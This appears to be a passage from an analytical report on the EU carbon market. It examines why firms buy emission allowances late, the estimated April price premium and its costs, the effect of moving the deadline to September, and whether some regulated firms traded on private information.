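Suppose firms expect allowances to cost €2 more in April, and the access cost is €5,000. A firm short of 1,000 allowances would save only €2,000 by buying early, so it waits. A firm short of 100,000 would save €200,000, so it buys early. The break-even point is a shortfall of 2,500 allowances. Both firms act sensibly, but when thousands of small firms wait, they all buy in the same month.

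In their full model, Borri and colleagues replace the fixed cost with a choice about how closely to follow the market. Each firm picks λ, the average number of chances to trade that it will have in a year. Its probability of getting at least one chance before the deadline is then 1 − e^(−λ). More chances cost more, and the cost rises with the square of λ. If *S* is the saving from buying early and ψ measures how costly attention is, the firm chooses λ to maximise

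*S*(1 − e^(−λ)) − ½ψλ².

A firm increases its attention, λ, until a little more would cost as much as it is expected to save, when *S*e^(−λ) = ψλ. The median estimated λ is 0.69, which gives a firm a 50% chance of trading before April. If that firm's potential saving, *S*, doubled, λ would rise to about 1.01 and the chance to 64%. The firm would still often miss the opportunity, because each increase in attention costs more than the last.

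Borri and colleagues estimate λ from how often each firm traded, so a firm that had no need to trade looks the same as one that found trading too costly. They therefore treat λ as a rough index of access, not a measured cost.

Both versions of the model explain why firms buy late. They explain less about the 37%, because a firm that waits until April and then buys has traded. A firm that makes no trades all year must either already have enough allowances or have a surplus that it doesn't sell, and the full model leaves out firms that expect a surplus. But the same reasoning extends to those firms, which will sell only if the allowances are worth more than the trouble of selling them.

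Baudry and colleagues estimated the costs of trading with a model that includes sellers. It matches how firms behaved in Phase 2 much better if trading costs a firm about €10,000 in each year it trades, plus €1 per allowance. At a price of €15, a firm would then have to sell more than about 710 allowances in a year to come out ahead. A firm with 200 to spare each year would lose money by selling them annually, but it could profit by saving them up and selling 1,000 every fifth year. Banking and access costs are therefore compatible explanations, since a fixed cost gives a firm a reason to trade rarely and banking allows it to.

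The €10,000 is an estimate, chosen because it makes the firms in the model behave most like real ones. It could therefore include anything else that discourages trading, such as worry about future allocations. According to *Emissions trading with transaction costs*, the model's match with real behavior improves most clearly for small firms and for "long" firms, which have more allowances than they need.

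Borri and colleagues think that access costs probably fell as the market developed, which could explain the decline in non-trading. These figures suggest that higher allowance prices may also have contributed, because the same costs matter less when allowances are expensive. At the average 2025 auction price of €73.43, a firm would need to sell only about 140 allowances to cover them. Cuts in free allocation would also reduce non-trading, because more firms would have a shortfall to cover.

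### What small firms pay, and what they do

Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria (2010), in *Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS*, measured what Irish firms spent on taking part in the pilot phase, including staff time, equipment, consultants and trading. The largest firms, which produced over half the emissions, spent an average of €0.05 per tonne. Small firms spent an average of €2.02 per tonne, more than 18% of the price of an allowance at the time. At that rate, a small firm emitting 10,000 tonnes a year would have spent about €20,000 a year.

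Most of these costs were administrative, and a firm has to monitor and report its emissions whether it trades or not, so the Irish figures overstate the cost of trading itself. They still show how heavily fixed costs fall on small firms, which could spend a good deal on the scheme before considering a trade.

Betz and Schmidt (2016), in *Transfer patterns in Phase I of the EU Emissions Trading System*, used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, to study transfers from 2005 to 2007. Borri and colleagues cite it as early evidence of low participation. Jaraite-Kažukauskė and Kazukauskas (2015), in *Do Transaction Costs Influence Firm Trading Behaviour in the European Emissions Trading*, found signs that the costs of gathering information and finding trading partners affected firms' trading in the same years, particularly for firms with few installations.

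In *Corporate emissions-trading behaviour during the first decade of the EU ETS*, Abrell, Cludius and colleagues (2021) found that these costs affected trading in every period up to 2014, not only when the market was new. Among the more than 6,000 companies in their data, those whose emissions exceeded their free allocation were more likely to trade than those with a surplus, and traded larger amounts. Abrell and colleagues suggest that the two groups may see the cost of holding allowances differently. A firm with a shortfall must eventually obtain allowances, while a firm that doesn't sell its surplus forgoes income but incurs no direct expense.

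Interviews from the United Kingdom, which set up a very similar scheme after leaving the EU's, show how access costs affect the way firms buy allowances. CAG Consultants' *Evaluation of the UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2023) is based on 73 telephone interviews with operators, traders and others. Firms that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year typically bought allowances once a year through a bank or broker, generally between January and April. They had no trading staff, and their allowances cost too little to justify a more elaborate plan. Larger firms spread their purchases over the year, and those above about 150,000 tonnes often had staff who could buy directly at auction or on an exchange.

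Even a firm that wants to trade needs somebody willing to deal with it. One industrial company told CAG Consultants that it could find only one trading partner when the UK market opened. Clearing firms, which guarantee payment in exchange trades, described strict financial checks on new clients, and one said it took no retail clients. Brokers reported that customers who used to buy once a year had begun buying monthly or even weekly as allowances became more expensive. This is consistent with the idea that a higher price can draw firms into the market even if access costs stay the same.

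CAG Consultants deliberately chose mostly large emitters, so they spoke to few of the small firms that are most likely not to trade. The small firms that bought allowances once a year would count as traders in the EU figures, but one small emitter in the study would not. It had surplus free allowances because it had already invested in cutting its emissions. It was keeping them because it expected its free allocation to shrink, and it also lacked the time and expertise to sell them directly.

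## Why do firms buy just before the deadline, and what does it cost them?

Many firms with a shortfall wait to buy allowances until the month in which they must surrender them, which was April until 2023. Borri and colleagues found that in April, operators bought an average of 197 million more allowances than they sold, compared with about 11 million more in a typical other month. April purchases made up 24% of a year's trading volume, whereas an even spread would have put about 8% in each month.

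From 2009 to 2022, allowance prices also tended to rise in April, by 8.6% on average. Firms that waited therefore seem to have paid more, and Borri and colleagues estimate the total extra cost at about €5.7 billion.

Firms clearly bunch their purchases just before the deadline, but it is much less certain that this raises the price. Their reasons for waiting matter for any comparison with compute, because a lack of cash or uncertainty about how many allowances it will need could delay an AI company as easily as a small brickworks.

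### April, day by day

The 8.6% is an average over 14 Aprils, calculated after capping the most extreme daily price changes. Without the cap, the average is 6.9%, and individual years vary so much that its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5% to 16.3%. The price rose in 11 of the 14 years.

Most of the rise came early in the month. The price rose by an average of 6.7% over the ten trading days that roughly cover 1 to 15 April, but by only 0.4% over the last two weeks before the deadline. Purchases were also concentrated early in the month. Operators received 53% of April's net transfers in the first fifteen days and only 13% after 23 April, so there was no general rush on the final day.

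The price did not fall back after the deadline either. Over the next ten trading days it rose by another 0.7% on average.

### Buying pressure or news?

A wave of purchases can raise the price of allowances because sellers ask for more when they have to sell many at once. But the price also rises when traders learn that allowances are scarcer than they thought. The authorities published each firm's verified emissions for the previous year at the beginning of April, and the price rose by an average of 4.4% over the following five trading days. Borri and colleagues accept that April returns may partly reflect this news.

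The timing fits both explanations, since the news and the purchases arrived together. The lack of a later fall in the price fits news better, because news changes an allowance's value permanently, whereas the effect of temporary buying should fade once the buying ends. Borri and colleagues suggest that intermediaries rebuild their stocks slowly, so the price may take longer than ten days to come down. Their data are consistent with this, since the 0.7% average has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which includes a fall of 3%. They concede that fourteen years of daily prices can't distinguish a slow fall from a permanent rise.

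The trouble with news as an explanation is that it should be bad about as often as it is good. For news to raise the price in April on average, traders would have to underestimate scarcity year after year without learning from it. A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 14 only about 3% of the time. (Allowances became much more expensive over the period, so the coin should perhaps be weighted a little towards heads.)

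August's average return was 6.9%, calculated by the same method as April's 8.6%, and no other month exceeded 4%. Yet no firm had to surrender allowances in August. One possible reason for the rise is that the European Commission used to halve the number of allowances it auctioned every August because trading slows over the holidays, according to Czapp, a commodity-market news site. If that explains the August rise, it supports the view that buying pressure raises prices in April, because traders knew about the smaller auctions in advance, as they knew about the April deadline, and the price still rose. If it doesn't, a month can average almost 7% over fourteen years without a deadline, and April's return is less remarkable.

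Borri and colleagues examined the link between buying and prices more directly, comparing weekly price changes with operators' net purchases from intermediaries over 691 weeks. When net purchases equalled the average weekly volume traded between the two groups, the price rose about 0.65 percentage points more than in a week with no net purchases. The difference was no larger in April than at other times. This is a correlation, and news of scarcity could both raise the price and prompt firms to buy in the same week.

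### Where the €5.7 billion comes from

Borri and colleagues estimate the extra cost by multiplying each April's net purchases by the allowance price at the time and then by 8.6%. By this estimate, a firm that bought 10,000 allowances at €20 paid €17,200 extra. The total over all firms and years is about €5.7 billion, or 1.8% of the value of everything operators traded.

The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Using each year's actual April return instead of the average raises the estimate to €7.5 billion. Using the uncapped average of 6.9% would lower it to about €4.6 billion, and that average is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

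The method probably overstates the cost in two ways. It applies the whole month's price rise to every purchase, although more than half of the allowances were traded in the first fifteen days, before some of that rise had happened. It also assumes that firms could have bought at March's price. One small firm could have done so, but if all of them had tried, March's price would have risen too.

The €5.7 billion is also not a loss to the economy, because sellers gain what late buyers overpay. The real costs of badly timed trading are smaller and harder to see, such as the cost to a bank of holding more or fewer allowances than it wants.

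### How the premium and the waiting determine each other

In Borri and colleagues' model, firms buy allowances early only if they expect waiting to be expensive, and the cost depends on how many firms wait.

In May, a firm expects to be *d* allowances short by the following April. It also expects the April price to exceed the earlier price by a fraction π, the surrender-month premium. Buying early would therefore save it *d* × π times the early price. The larger this saving, the higher the firm sets λ, its average number of chances to trade per year.

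With probability e^(−λ) the firm gets no chance to buy before April and has to buy all *d* allowances at the deadline, so on average it leaves *d* × e^(−λ) until then. Summing this over all firms gives *D*(π), the number of allowances firms still need in April. *D*(π) falls as the premium π rises, because a higher premium makes firms more attentive and they leave fewer allowances to buy at the deadline.

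Intermediaries then have to supply these allowances from their stocks. Operators rely on them heavily. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, found that ten participants buy 90% of auctioned allowances, because most operators prefer to get theirs through intermediaries, according to an announcement carried by Mondo Visione. In 2025 banks and investment firms accounted for about 62% of all trading volume, as ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) reports. An intermediary that sells a lot at once ends up with fewer allowances than it wants to hold, so the more it has to supply, the more it charges. Borri and colleagues write this as

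π = φ*D*(π).

Here φ is how much the premium rises for each extra allowance intermediaries must supply at the deadline, and it is smaller when they have more capacity. The estimate is 4.06 × 10⁻¹⁰, so every 100 million allowances that firms wait until April to buy add about 4% to the price.

The premium appears on both sides of the equation because the premium firms expect affects the one that results. If they expected none, no firm would pay to buy early, and all of them buying in April would create a large premium. If they expected an enormous one, nearly all would buy early and the premium would almost disappear. The expected and actual premiums match at only one value in between.

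For example, if identical firms were short a total of 335 million allowances and all waited to buy, the premium would be 13.6%. If the cost of following the market led each firm to choose λ = 0.69, each would have a 50% chance of buying early. Firms would then meet half of their demand early, and the remaining demand for 167.5 million allowances would produce a premium of 6.8%.

Now double the intermediaries' capacity, which halves φ. If firms carried on as before, the premium would also halve, to 3.4%. But a premium of 3.4% is less worth avoiding, so firms would pay less attention. They would leave 64% of their demand until April, and the premium would be 4.4%. At 4.4% they would pay a little more attention again, leave 59%, and face a premium of 4.0%. The adjustments get smaller until the premium settles at about 4.1%, with 60% of demand left until April. (At each step, firms choose λ so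 that πe^(−λ) = 0.049λ, where 0.049 is the value that makes them choose 0.69 at the start.)

The table also shows what happens if the cost of following the market halves. The last column gives results from Borri and colleagues' calibrated model, in which each of 7,367 operators has its own shortfalls and access costs.

| What changes | Demand left until April | Premium | Change in premium | Change in the calibrated model |
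|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 6.8% | – | – |
| Intermediaries' capacity doubles | 60% | 4.1% | −40% | −38% |
| Access cost halves | 40% | 5.5% | −19% | −21% |
| Both | 50% | 3.4% | −50% | −50% |

When both change together, the saving from buying early and its cost fall by the same proportion. Firms then have no reason to change their behaviour, and the premium falls by exactly half.

The calibrated model also starts from a premium of 6.8%, which costs late buyers about €237 million a year. Doubling intermediaries' capacity reduces that cost by only 22%, because more firms then pay the smaller premium. Borri and colleagues prove that some offsetting always happens in their model. However much firms differ, a 1% fall in φ lowers the premium by between 0.5% and 1%.

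### How well the model fits

The best evidence for the model comes from which firms buy late. Borri and colleagues used each firm's earlier years to estimate how likely it was to reach April without having traded. They then compared firms with similar shortfalls and emissions, using about 41,000 yearly records, and found that firms with a 10% higher probability bought about 2.6% more in April.

The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but the simplest version of the model predicts 10%. Borri and colleagues attribute the difference partly to imprecise estimates of shortfalls and to firms' use of banked allowances. The test also can't show why a firm buys late, because a firm that waits every year because it is short of cash would produce the same result as one that waits because it has no trading staff.

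The evidence about prices is much weaker. Across the fourteen years, the model's predictions of late demand have a correlation of 0.82 with actual April purchases, but almost all of this comes from a single change in 2013, when power producers lost most of their free allowances and both the predictions and the purchases jumped. Within each phase the correlation is −0.07, so the model doesn't help predict which Aprils will see more buying than others under the same rules. Leaving out the Aprils of 2013 and 2021, when firms had to settle accounts for the end of a phase, raises the correlation only to 0.25.

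The price also did not rise more in years when the model predicts more late demand (the squared correlation is 0.0001). The estimate of φ therefore rests on averages. It is roughly how strong the effect of late buying would have to be to cause the whole average April rise. φ can reasonably be used to work out what would happen if the model were true, but it is not evidence that the model is true. The calibration also counts every April in which the price fell as zero, which raises the average from 6.9% to 10.3%. Borri and colleagues trust the percentage changes more than the amounts in euros, but those changes, including their estimates for staggered deadlines, still depend on late buying being what raises the price.

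The model also assumes, without explaining why, that banks don't buy allowances in March and sell them in April until the premium disappears. Borri and colleagues argue that the amount of late demand limits the possible profit, and that banks don't know in March what the emissions data will show. The trade was risky, since it would have lost money in three years out of fourteen. But banks often take risks for a smaller expected return than 6.9% in a month, so a premium that large should have attracted more of them.

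Two other simplifications affect the size of the premium. The model leaves out firms that have spare allowances and could lower the price by selling them in April. It also assumes that firms are equally attentive all year, but they probably look at their allowances more closely once they have their verified emissions. This may be why the model puts only 12% of the year's trading volume in April instead of 24%.

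### Waiting to save cash

A firm may also wait to avoid paying for allowances eleven months before it needs them. In *Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging*, Biais, Hombert and colleagues (2026) studied 966 emitters from 2014 to 2020. Emitters with less capital of their own held fewer allowances, bought them later in the compliance year, and relied more on futures, which let a firm fix the price now and pay most of it on delivery.

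A firm that appears to buy late may therefore have fixed its price months earlier. Suppose a firm agrees in June to buy 10,000 allowances at €50 from its bank, for delivery in April. The registry shows a purchase in April, so the calculation behind the €5.7 billion would count April's price rise as a cost to the firm, even though the firm paid the price agreed in June. The firm did pay for the delay. Biais and colleagues found that futures cost about 0.8% a year more than allowances after accounting for interest. On a €50 allowance that is 40 cents a year, compared with the €4.30 implied by a premium of 8.6%.

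Deliveries under futures contracts can't explain all of the April rise in purchases. According to Czapp, firms preparing for the April deadline favoured contracts for delivery in March. Net purchases were usually second-highest in December, when the most traded contract expires, so futures deliveries do appear in the registry, but largely in months other than April.

Some of the purchases recorded in April may only be transfers between two companies in the same group, which count as trades. Biais and colleagues explain that companies under the cap often trade through a central person holding account and then move the allowances to their installations' operator accounts. If a group's trading arm bought allowances steadily all year and passed them on to its factories in April, the factories would appear to have waited for the deadline. The April total therefore combines late decisions to buy,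 late deliveries of earlier purchases, and transfers within groups. The model describes only the late decisions, and nobody has measured their share of the total.

### When the deadline moved to September

In 2024 the deadline for surrendering allowances moved to the end of September, while the deadline for reporting verified emissions stayed at the end of March. This change helps separate the effect of buying pressure on prices from the effect of news. The April price rises should have moved to September if the surrender deadline caused them, but stayed in April if the cause was news from the emissions reports.

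The change is a better test because the EU moved both dates for administrative reasons, not in response to April prices. It had begun to adjust free allocations when a plant's output changed by more than 15%, and Czapp reports that collecting data from more than 11,000 plants took too long for the allowances to go out in February.

Traders told Czapp of "a near absence of late demand" before the first September deadline, and buyers were picking up allowances for future use whenever the price dipped. But firms had 17 months to buy allowances for their 2023 emissions, instead of the usual 12, so the model would predict a weaker rush that year. If a firm is equally attentive each month and has a 50% chance of not having traded after 12 months, its chance of not having traded after 17 months is about 37%. The Commission also stopped halving its August auctions, so more allowances were for sale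 just before the new deadline.

The futures market adapted quickly to the new deadline. Contracts for August 2024 delivery peaked at more than 64 million tonnes, over six times the previous record for an August contract, as firms arranged to receive allowances shortly before they needed them. Carbon Pulse's *New compliance deadline drives earlier trade in quarterly, August EUA contracts* (2024) reports data showing that traders took positions up to three years ahead, much earlier than before. Carbon Pulse's *Shift in EUA open interest reflects gradual transition to new compliance calendar* (2025) reports that by January 2025 positions were moving from the first quarter towards the summer, though the older contracts remained busy. This is good evidence that firms plan their deliveries around the deadline, and it shows that many do so well in advance.

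Evidence of a rush was stronger a year later. Allowances reached €76.05 on 5 September 2025, the highest price since February, and an analyst quoted in S&P Global's *EU carbon prices hit six-month highs as compliance demand intensifies* (2025) said industrial clients were late in covering their emissions. But gas prices were also rising, which tends to raise demand for allowances, and shipping companies were about to surrender allowances for the first time. The same analyst recalled that prices had been weak in September 2024.

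Before the 2026 deadline, a trader quoted in S&P Global's *EU allowances to remain well supported in Q4* (2026) said most firms had fixed their prices well ahead. He expected late buying by smaller installations, airlines and shipping companies to provide "a couple of euros of support, not ten". With allowances at about €83, two euros is 2.4%, whereas the old average April return of 8.6% would be about €7. This is one trader's opinion, but it suggests the deadline now affects the price much less than that average implies.

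April prices also reveal little about the effect of deadlines, because other events had far larger effects on the price. In 2023, the last year with an April deadline, the price fell to a three-month low four days before firms had to surrender their allowances, S&P Global (2023) reported. In April 2025, with no deadline that month, it dropped to a five-month low of about €65 after President Trump announced new tariffs, according to the energy publication RiEnergia.

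Prices alone will take a long time to settle the question. April allowance returns had a year-to-year standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If September returns vary as much, it would take about fourteen years of data for an average rise of 8.6% to be two standard errors above zero. Registry data should show much sooner whether the purchases moved, since transfers made before the first September deadline are due to be published in October 2027.

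### Late buying in other carbon markets

The United Kingdom's scheme also has an April deadline, and its smaller emitters usually buy once a year, between January and April, which resembles the EU pattern. But CAG Consultants' interviews don't show how many allowances were traded in April alone or whether the price rose.

The rules of China's national carbon market should make late buying more of a problem. According to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, the system covered 2,257 companies in 2021 and 2022, and they surrendered allowances for both years in 2023. As of early 2024, only companies under the cap could trade, and the rules did not allow futures. Companies therefore needed allowances for two years by one deadline, and a late buyer could not turn to a bank but had to find another company under the cap that was willing to sell.

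Other Chinese rules reduce how much companies have to buy. The government adjusts free allocations so that no coal plant's shortfall exceeds 20% of its emissions. For 2021 and 2022, a company that was short by at least 10% could also apply to borrow up to half of its shortfall from its next allocation. A plant that emitted a million tonnes and was 200,000 allowances short might have needed to buy only 100,000.

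Chinese power companies could not work out exactly how many allowances they would need for 2021 and 2022 until March 2023, when the environment ministry published the allocation plan for those years. Following the market more closely before then would not have helped them much.

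## Do some regulated firms trade on private information?

A regulated firm that buys allowances once a year, just before the deadline, probably has no view on where the price is going. Other regulated firms trade all year, and about 10% trade more than four times as many allowances as they surrender. Borri and colleagues found that when regulated firms buy more from intermediaries than they sell to them, the price tends to rise over the following months. Some of these firms may know something about future scarcity that the rest of the market doesn't, much as an AI company would know its own plans before anyone else. But there are more ordinary explanations, and the pattern is much weaker in the later years of the data.

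### How the test works

For each month, Borri and colleagues add up the allowances that operators bought from intermediaries, *B*, and those they sold to intermediaries, *S*. The operator flow imbalance is

*F* = (*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *S*).

If operators buy 30 million allowances and sell 10 million in a month, the imbalance is 20/40, or 0.5. It is 1 if they only buy and −1 if they only sell. From 2005 to 2022 the imbalance averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so operators as a group often swung between heavy buying and heavy selling. Because the formula divides by the month's total trade, a quiet month counts as much as a busy April.

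The test compares each month's imbalance with the change in the allowance price over the next *h* months, *r*ₕ:

*r*ₕ = *c* + β*F* + error.

The constant *c* differs by calendar month, so the usual rise in April can't produce the result by itself. If β is zero, as the frictionless benchmark implies for routine purchases, knowing the imbalance doesn't help predict the price.

Borri and colleagues found a positive β over every period they tested, from one to twelve months. The table shows how much higher the return was, in percentage points, when the imbalance was 0.55 higher.

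| Return over the following | 2005–2022 | 2008–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Three months | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| Twelve months | 72 | 29 |

These are logarithmic returns, so 18.8 points is a price rise of about 21%, and 72 points is roughly a doubling. Effects this large are surprising in a market with hundreds of professional traders. They could last partly because the three-year delay in publishing transfers kept other traders from seeing the imbalance.

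The pilot phase accounts for much of the effect. Without it, the three-month β falls from 0.342 to 0.153. Logarithmic returns give the collapse in pilot-phase prices a lot of weight. A fall from €10 to €1 counts as −230 points, while a rise from €10 to €20 counts as 69. A few months of heavy selling by operators before the collapse could therefore strongly influence the full-sample result. Leaving out a single year can reduce the twelve-month β from 1.316 to 0.529.

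From 2013 onwards the estimates are even smaller, and too imprecise to establish an effect. Borri and colleagues suggest that prices reflected information faster as the market matured. But a real effect could also be hard to detect with fewer than ten years of data. Either way, the case for prediction depends heavily on the market's first eight years.

### Which firms' purchases predict prices

If private information is the reason, the purchases of active traders should predict prices best. In Borri and colleagues' model, a firm with a private signal expects the price to rise by μ euros more than public information suggests. It buys *n* extra allowances to maximise

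μ*n* − ½γ*n*²,

where γ measures how costly or risky it is to hold them. The best choice is *n* = μ/γ. With μ at €2 and γ at 0.0001, the firm buys 20,000 allowances. But it can do this only when it has a chance to trade, so a firm that rarely looks at the market will miss most opportunities to use what it knows.

The price also has to adjust slowly. If other traders could tell why the firm was buying, the price would jump immediately and the purchase would not predict later price changes. The model assumes slow adjustment without explaining it, so it describes how informed trading could produce the pattern but gives no independent reason to think it did.

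To test the prediction, Borri and colleagues split operators into two halves by how many trades they made over the whole study period, and calculated an imbalance for each half. Only the frequent traders' imbalance predicted returns, and it did so over every period tested. Over three months, β was 0.331 for the frequent traders and 0.012 for the others.

Firms in the first group did not have to trade often to count as "frequent" traders. The median operator made only ten trades between 2005 and 2022, so a firm that bought once a year through its bank could qualify if the cap covered it for long enough. The estimate for the other half is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±0.25, so these firms' purchases may also have had some predictive power.

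The frequent traders also aren't the same group as the 10% of operators that trade more than four times what they surrender. That 10% may include some speculators, but it would also include a factory that closed for most of a year, surrendered 1,000 allowances and sold 5,000 spare ones. The test by number of trades doesn't show whether this group's purchases predict prices.

### What the €13 billion measures

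Borri and colleagues also calculated how much operators' trades had gained or saved them three months later. They multiplied each month's net purchases by the allowance price and by the percentage change in the price over the next three months. A net purchase of 10 million allowances at €20 would add €20 million to the total if the price rose to €22, as would a net sale of 10 million at €20 if the price fell to €18. The total over the period is about €13 billion, or 3.8% of the value of all trade between operators and intermediaries.

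This total is not realised profit, because most operators surrender the allowances they buy rather than sell them at the higher price. A steelmaker that buys at €20 before the price rises to €22 saves money compared with buying later, but it earns no trading income. The choice of three months is also arbitrary. The total would be about €5.5 billion after one month and €25 billion after six.

The calculation also doesn't separate gains from foresight from gains due to a rising market. From 2013 to 2020, operators bought about 7.5 billion allowances and sold 2.7 billion. The price rose from less than €10 in 2017 to more than €60 in 2022, so a firm that bought the same number every month would also have shown a large gain. A measure of foresight would have to subtract what operators would have gained by spreading their purchases evenly.

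The same April purchases can count towards both of the study's main totals. They are part of the €5.7 billion that late buyers overpaid, because the price had risen during April, and part of the €13 billion if the price kept rising until July.

In an earlier version of the study, *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets*, Borri, Liu and colleagues (2024) were much more definite. They wrote that the heavy traders "possess private information", put their profit at about €8 billion, and called the imbalance the "Speculator Ratio". The 2026 version gives the imbalance a neutral name, says that the results are consistent with some operators trading on information, and states that the €13 billion is not an estimate of realised profits. However, the estimated effect over three months (β) rose from 0.166 to 0.342 after the team added two years of data and switched from spot to futures prices. That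 doubling is itself a reason for some caution about the estimate.

### Other explanations

Operators' buying tends to continue from one month to the next. In the data from 2008 on, about 67% of an unusual imbalance remains after one month, 45% after two and 30% after three. If continued buying pushes up the price, this month's purchases will predict next month's return even if no firm has private information.

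A rough calculation suggests that continued buying is only part of the explanation. An imbalance of 0.55 equals about 2.4 weeks of average trade between operators and intermediaries, and the extra buying that typically follows over the next three months equals another 3.4 weeks. By Borri and colleagues' weekly estimate, each week's worth of net buying goes with a price rise of about 0.65 percentage points. The 3.4 weeks of later buying would therefore go with a rise of about 2.2 points, compared with the 8.4 in the table. The weekly estimate is probably too low, because allowances reach the registry some time after the trade, so continued buying may explain more.

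The effect grows with time, whereas the price should fall back if the purchases only put temporary pressure on it. Demand from the surrender deadline doesn't explain the effect either, because leaving out every three-month period that includes April only reduces β from 0.342 to 0.306.

A stricter version of the test gives each compliance year its own constant, which removes differences between years. Over three months β falls only to 0.282, but over twelve months it falls from 1.316 to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the twelve-month result comes mostly from prices rising in years when operators bought heavily. Borri and colleagues object that this version leaves too little variation for any monthly measure to predict anything. Their objection is reasonable, but the data cover only seventeen years, which is also a small number on which to base a claim about private information.

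Intermediaries' stocks of allowances could also affect prices. A bank that holds more allowances than it wants will eventually sell some, which lowers the price, and a bank that has sold too many will buy some back. Borri and colleagues estimated these stocks by adding up intermediaries' net purchases since 2005. Larger stocks were followed by lower returns, but the running total has a strong long-term trend. Once they removed it, the relationship disappeared and operators' purchases predicted prices about as well as before. The registry data don't include what intermediaries held at the start, so this is weaker evidence than actual stock figures would be.

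Companies that also have a person account make up only about 7% of the companies with operator accounts, but they took part in 61% of the trade between the two types of account. Excluding all of that trade reduces β over three months only to 0.280. This is reassuring about the split between operators and intermediaries, but slightly awkward for the idea that large firms with trading desks are behind the result, since the exclusion removes many of them. (It doesn't remove groups that trade through a separate subsidiary.)

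The registry's dates are a harder problem because they are delivery dates, as Lausen, Glock and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trading activities and strategies in the European carbon market*. If an operator agreed in January to take delivery in December, the purchase recorded in December reflects only what the operator knew in January.

A power company with analysts who study weather forecasts, gas prices and draft laws might predict the allowance price better than its competitors using only public information. In Borri and colleagues' model, its better forecast would have the same effect as private information. Their results are good evidence that active operators' purchases predicted prices in the market's early years, but they don't show whether those operators had private information or were better at analysing public information.

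### Utilities that trade like banks

In a study for the German Environment Agency, Lausen and colleagues chose ten large utilities and ten banks, funds and trading houses, and reconstructed their transfers from January 2013 to April 2016. Eight of the utilities seemed to trade mainly to hedge, which means fixing the price of allowances they would need later. The other two, Norway's Statkraft and the Czech company CEZ, looked more like financial firms.

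Statkraft and CEZ seemed to focus on carry trades. In a carry trade, a firm might buy an allowance for €6 and at the same time sell a futures contract for delivery in December at €6.10. Whichever way the price moves, it earns ten cents minus the cost of tying up €6 until December. The firm needs low-cost funding and a trading desk, but it doesn't need to predict the price. A firm that did this often could easily trade more than four times as many allowances as it surrenders without any private information.

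Some of the hedgers also made carry trades. Vattenfall, EDF and Engie mainly bought futures to cover their own emissions, but their accounts also showed regular inflows of allowances soon followed by outflows. E.ON, RWE and Enel hedged without visible carry trades. Lausen and colleagues had to infer these strategies from deliveries. All ten companies were large and active, so they don't represent operators in general.

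Carbon Pulse's *When a utility thinks it's a financial* (2022) reported on this kind of evidence while EU lawmakers were considering limits on trading by some firms that don't have to surrender allowances. Those limits would not have stopped Statkraft and CEZ from trading, because both must surrender allowances.

### The dispute over speculation

The political argument has mostly been about banks and funds. Berta, Gautherat and Gun (2017), cited by Borri and colleagues, found that most of the trading volume went through financial accounts, while regulated firms traded little and mostly for compliance. They called the market "a bubble of compliance in a whirlpool of speculation". *Financials Threaten to Undermine the Functioning of Emissions Markets* (Quemin and Pahle, 2023) documents the growing role of financial participants.

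In October 2021, as energy prices rose sharply, the European Commission asked ESMA to examine the trading of allowances. ESMA's *Emission allowances and associated derivatives* (2022) reported no major abnormality and concluded that prices seemed to have followed market fundamentals. It recommended monitoring investors who buy allowances and hold them for a long time, because this leaves fewer for firms that need them, but it had found little effect by then. It also gave arguments for and against limiting the size of any one trader's position, but didn't recommend a limit.

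An announcement carried by Mondo Visione reported no significant problem with the market's integrity in 2024, and ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) reached the same conclusion for 2025. On an average day in 2025, 425 investment funds held 9% of all positions in allowance derivatives. Together they had bought contracts for about 48 million more allowances than they had sold. Regulated firms and other non-financial companies had a net position of 368 million allowances, and banks and investment firms mostly held the opposite positions.

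Those averages hide large changes. Funds built up record net positions during 2025, when they expected supply to tighten, and cut them sharply in early 2026 as the price fell from €90 in January to €64 in March. ESMA notes that funds' positions tend to follow the price. Funds that buy after the price rises and sell after it falls could amplify its movements, but the same pattern would appear if funds and the price were both responding to news.

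This evidence does not establish whether particular operators have traded on private information. ESMA found that prices followed fundamentals, but some firms could still have learned about those fundamentals before others did.

### When emissions data halved the price

In April 2006 an allowance cost about €30. The system was in its second year, and nobody yet knew the capped firms' total emissions for the first. In the last week of the month, several governments, including those of the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, released national figures before the Commission's planned publication in May. Firms had emitted less than their allowances covered, and the price fell by about half within days.

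Anyone who had known the totals a week earlier could have sold at €30 and bought back at €15. Government officials were in the best position to know them. A firm knew only its own emissions, but for a large utility with plants in several countries, those were a useful sample. If it had allowances left over almost everywhere, it had some reason to suspect that other firms did too.

Later releases have been less dramatic because traders now have many years of emissions data and can estimate the next figure fairly well. But ESMA reports that trading still spiked in April 2025 on the day the Commission published verified emissions.

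### What large emitters have to disclose

Allowances have been financial instruments under EU law since January 2018, so the EU's market-abuse rules apply to them in full. Most of the trades that Borri and colleagues studied took place before then. The rules forbid market manipulation, trading on inside information and disclosing it unlawfully. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would be likely to affect the price significantly if published. According to ESMA, betting on the future price is legal if it involves no manipulation or misuse of inside information.

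Large emitters that trade allowances also have to publish inside information about their own operations, such as a plan to close a power station. Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator, explains that the duty applies to companies that exceed either of two thresholds:

- emissions of 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year
- a rated thermal input of 2,430 megawatts, which measures how much fuel energy their plants can take in

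Both thresholds apply to whole corporate groups. If one subsidiary emits 4 million tonnes and another 3 million, the group is over the first threshold, and ESMA says each subsidiary that trades allowances must disclose. Companies can publish the information on sites such as the EEX Transparency Platform, and disclosures they make there under the EU's energy-market rules can also satisfy this duty.

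A company may delay disclosure to protect a legitimate interest, as long as the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays confidential. It must explain the delay to the regulator afterwards, or on request in some countries. It must also keep a list of everyone with access to the information, and its senior managers must report their own trades in allowances.

Enforcing these rules depends on knowing who is trading. In 2022 ESMA recommended changing the registry so that supervisors could identify individual account holders, and in 2026 it was still asking the EU to require a standard company identifier for every trading account.

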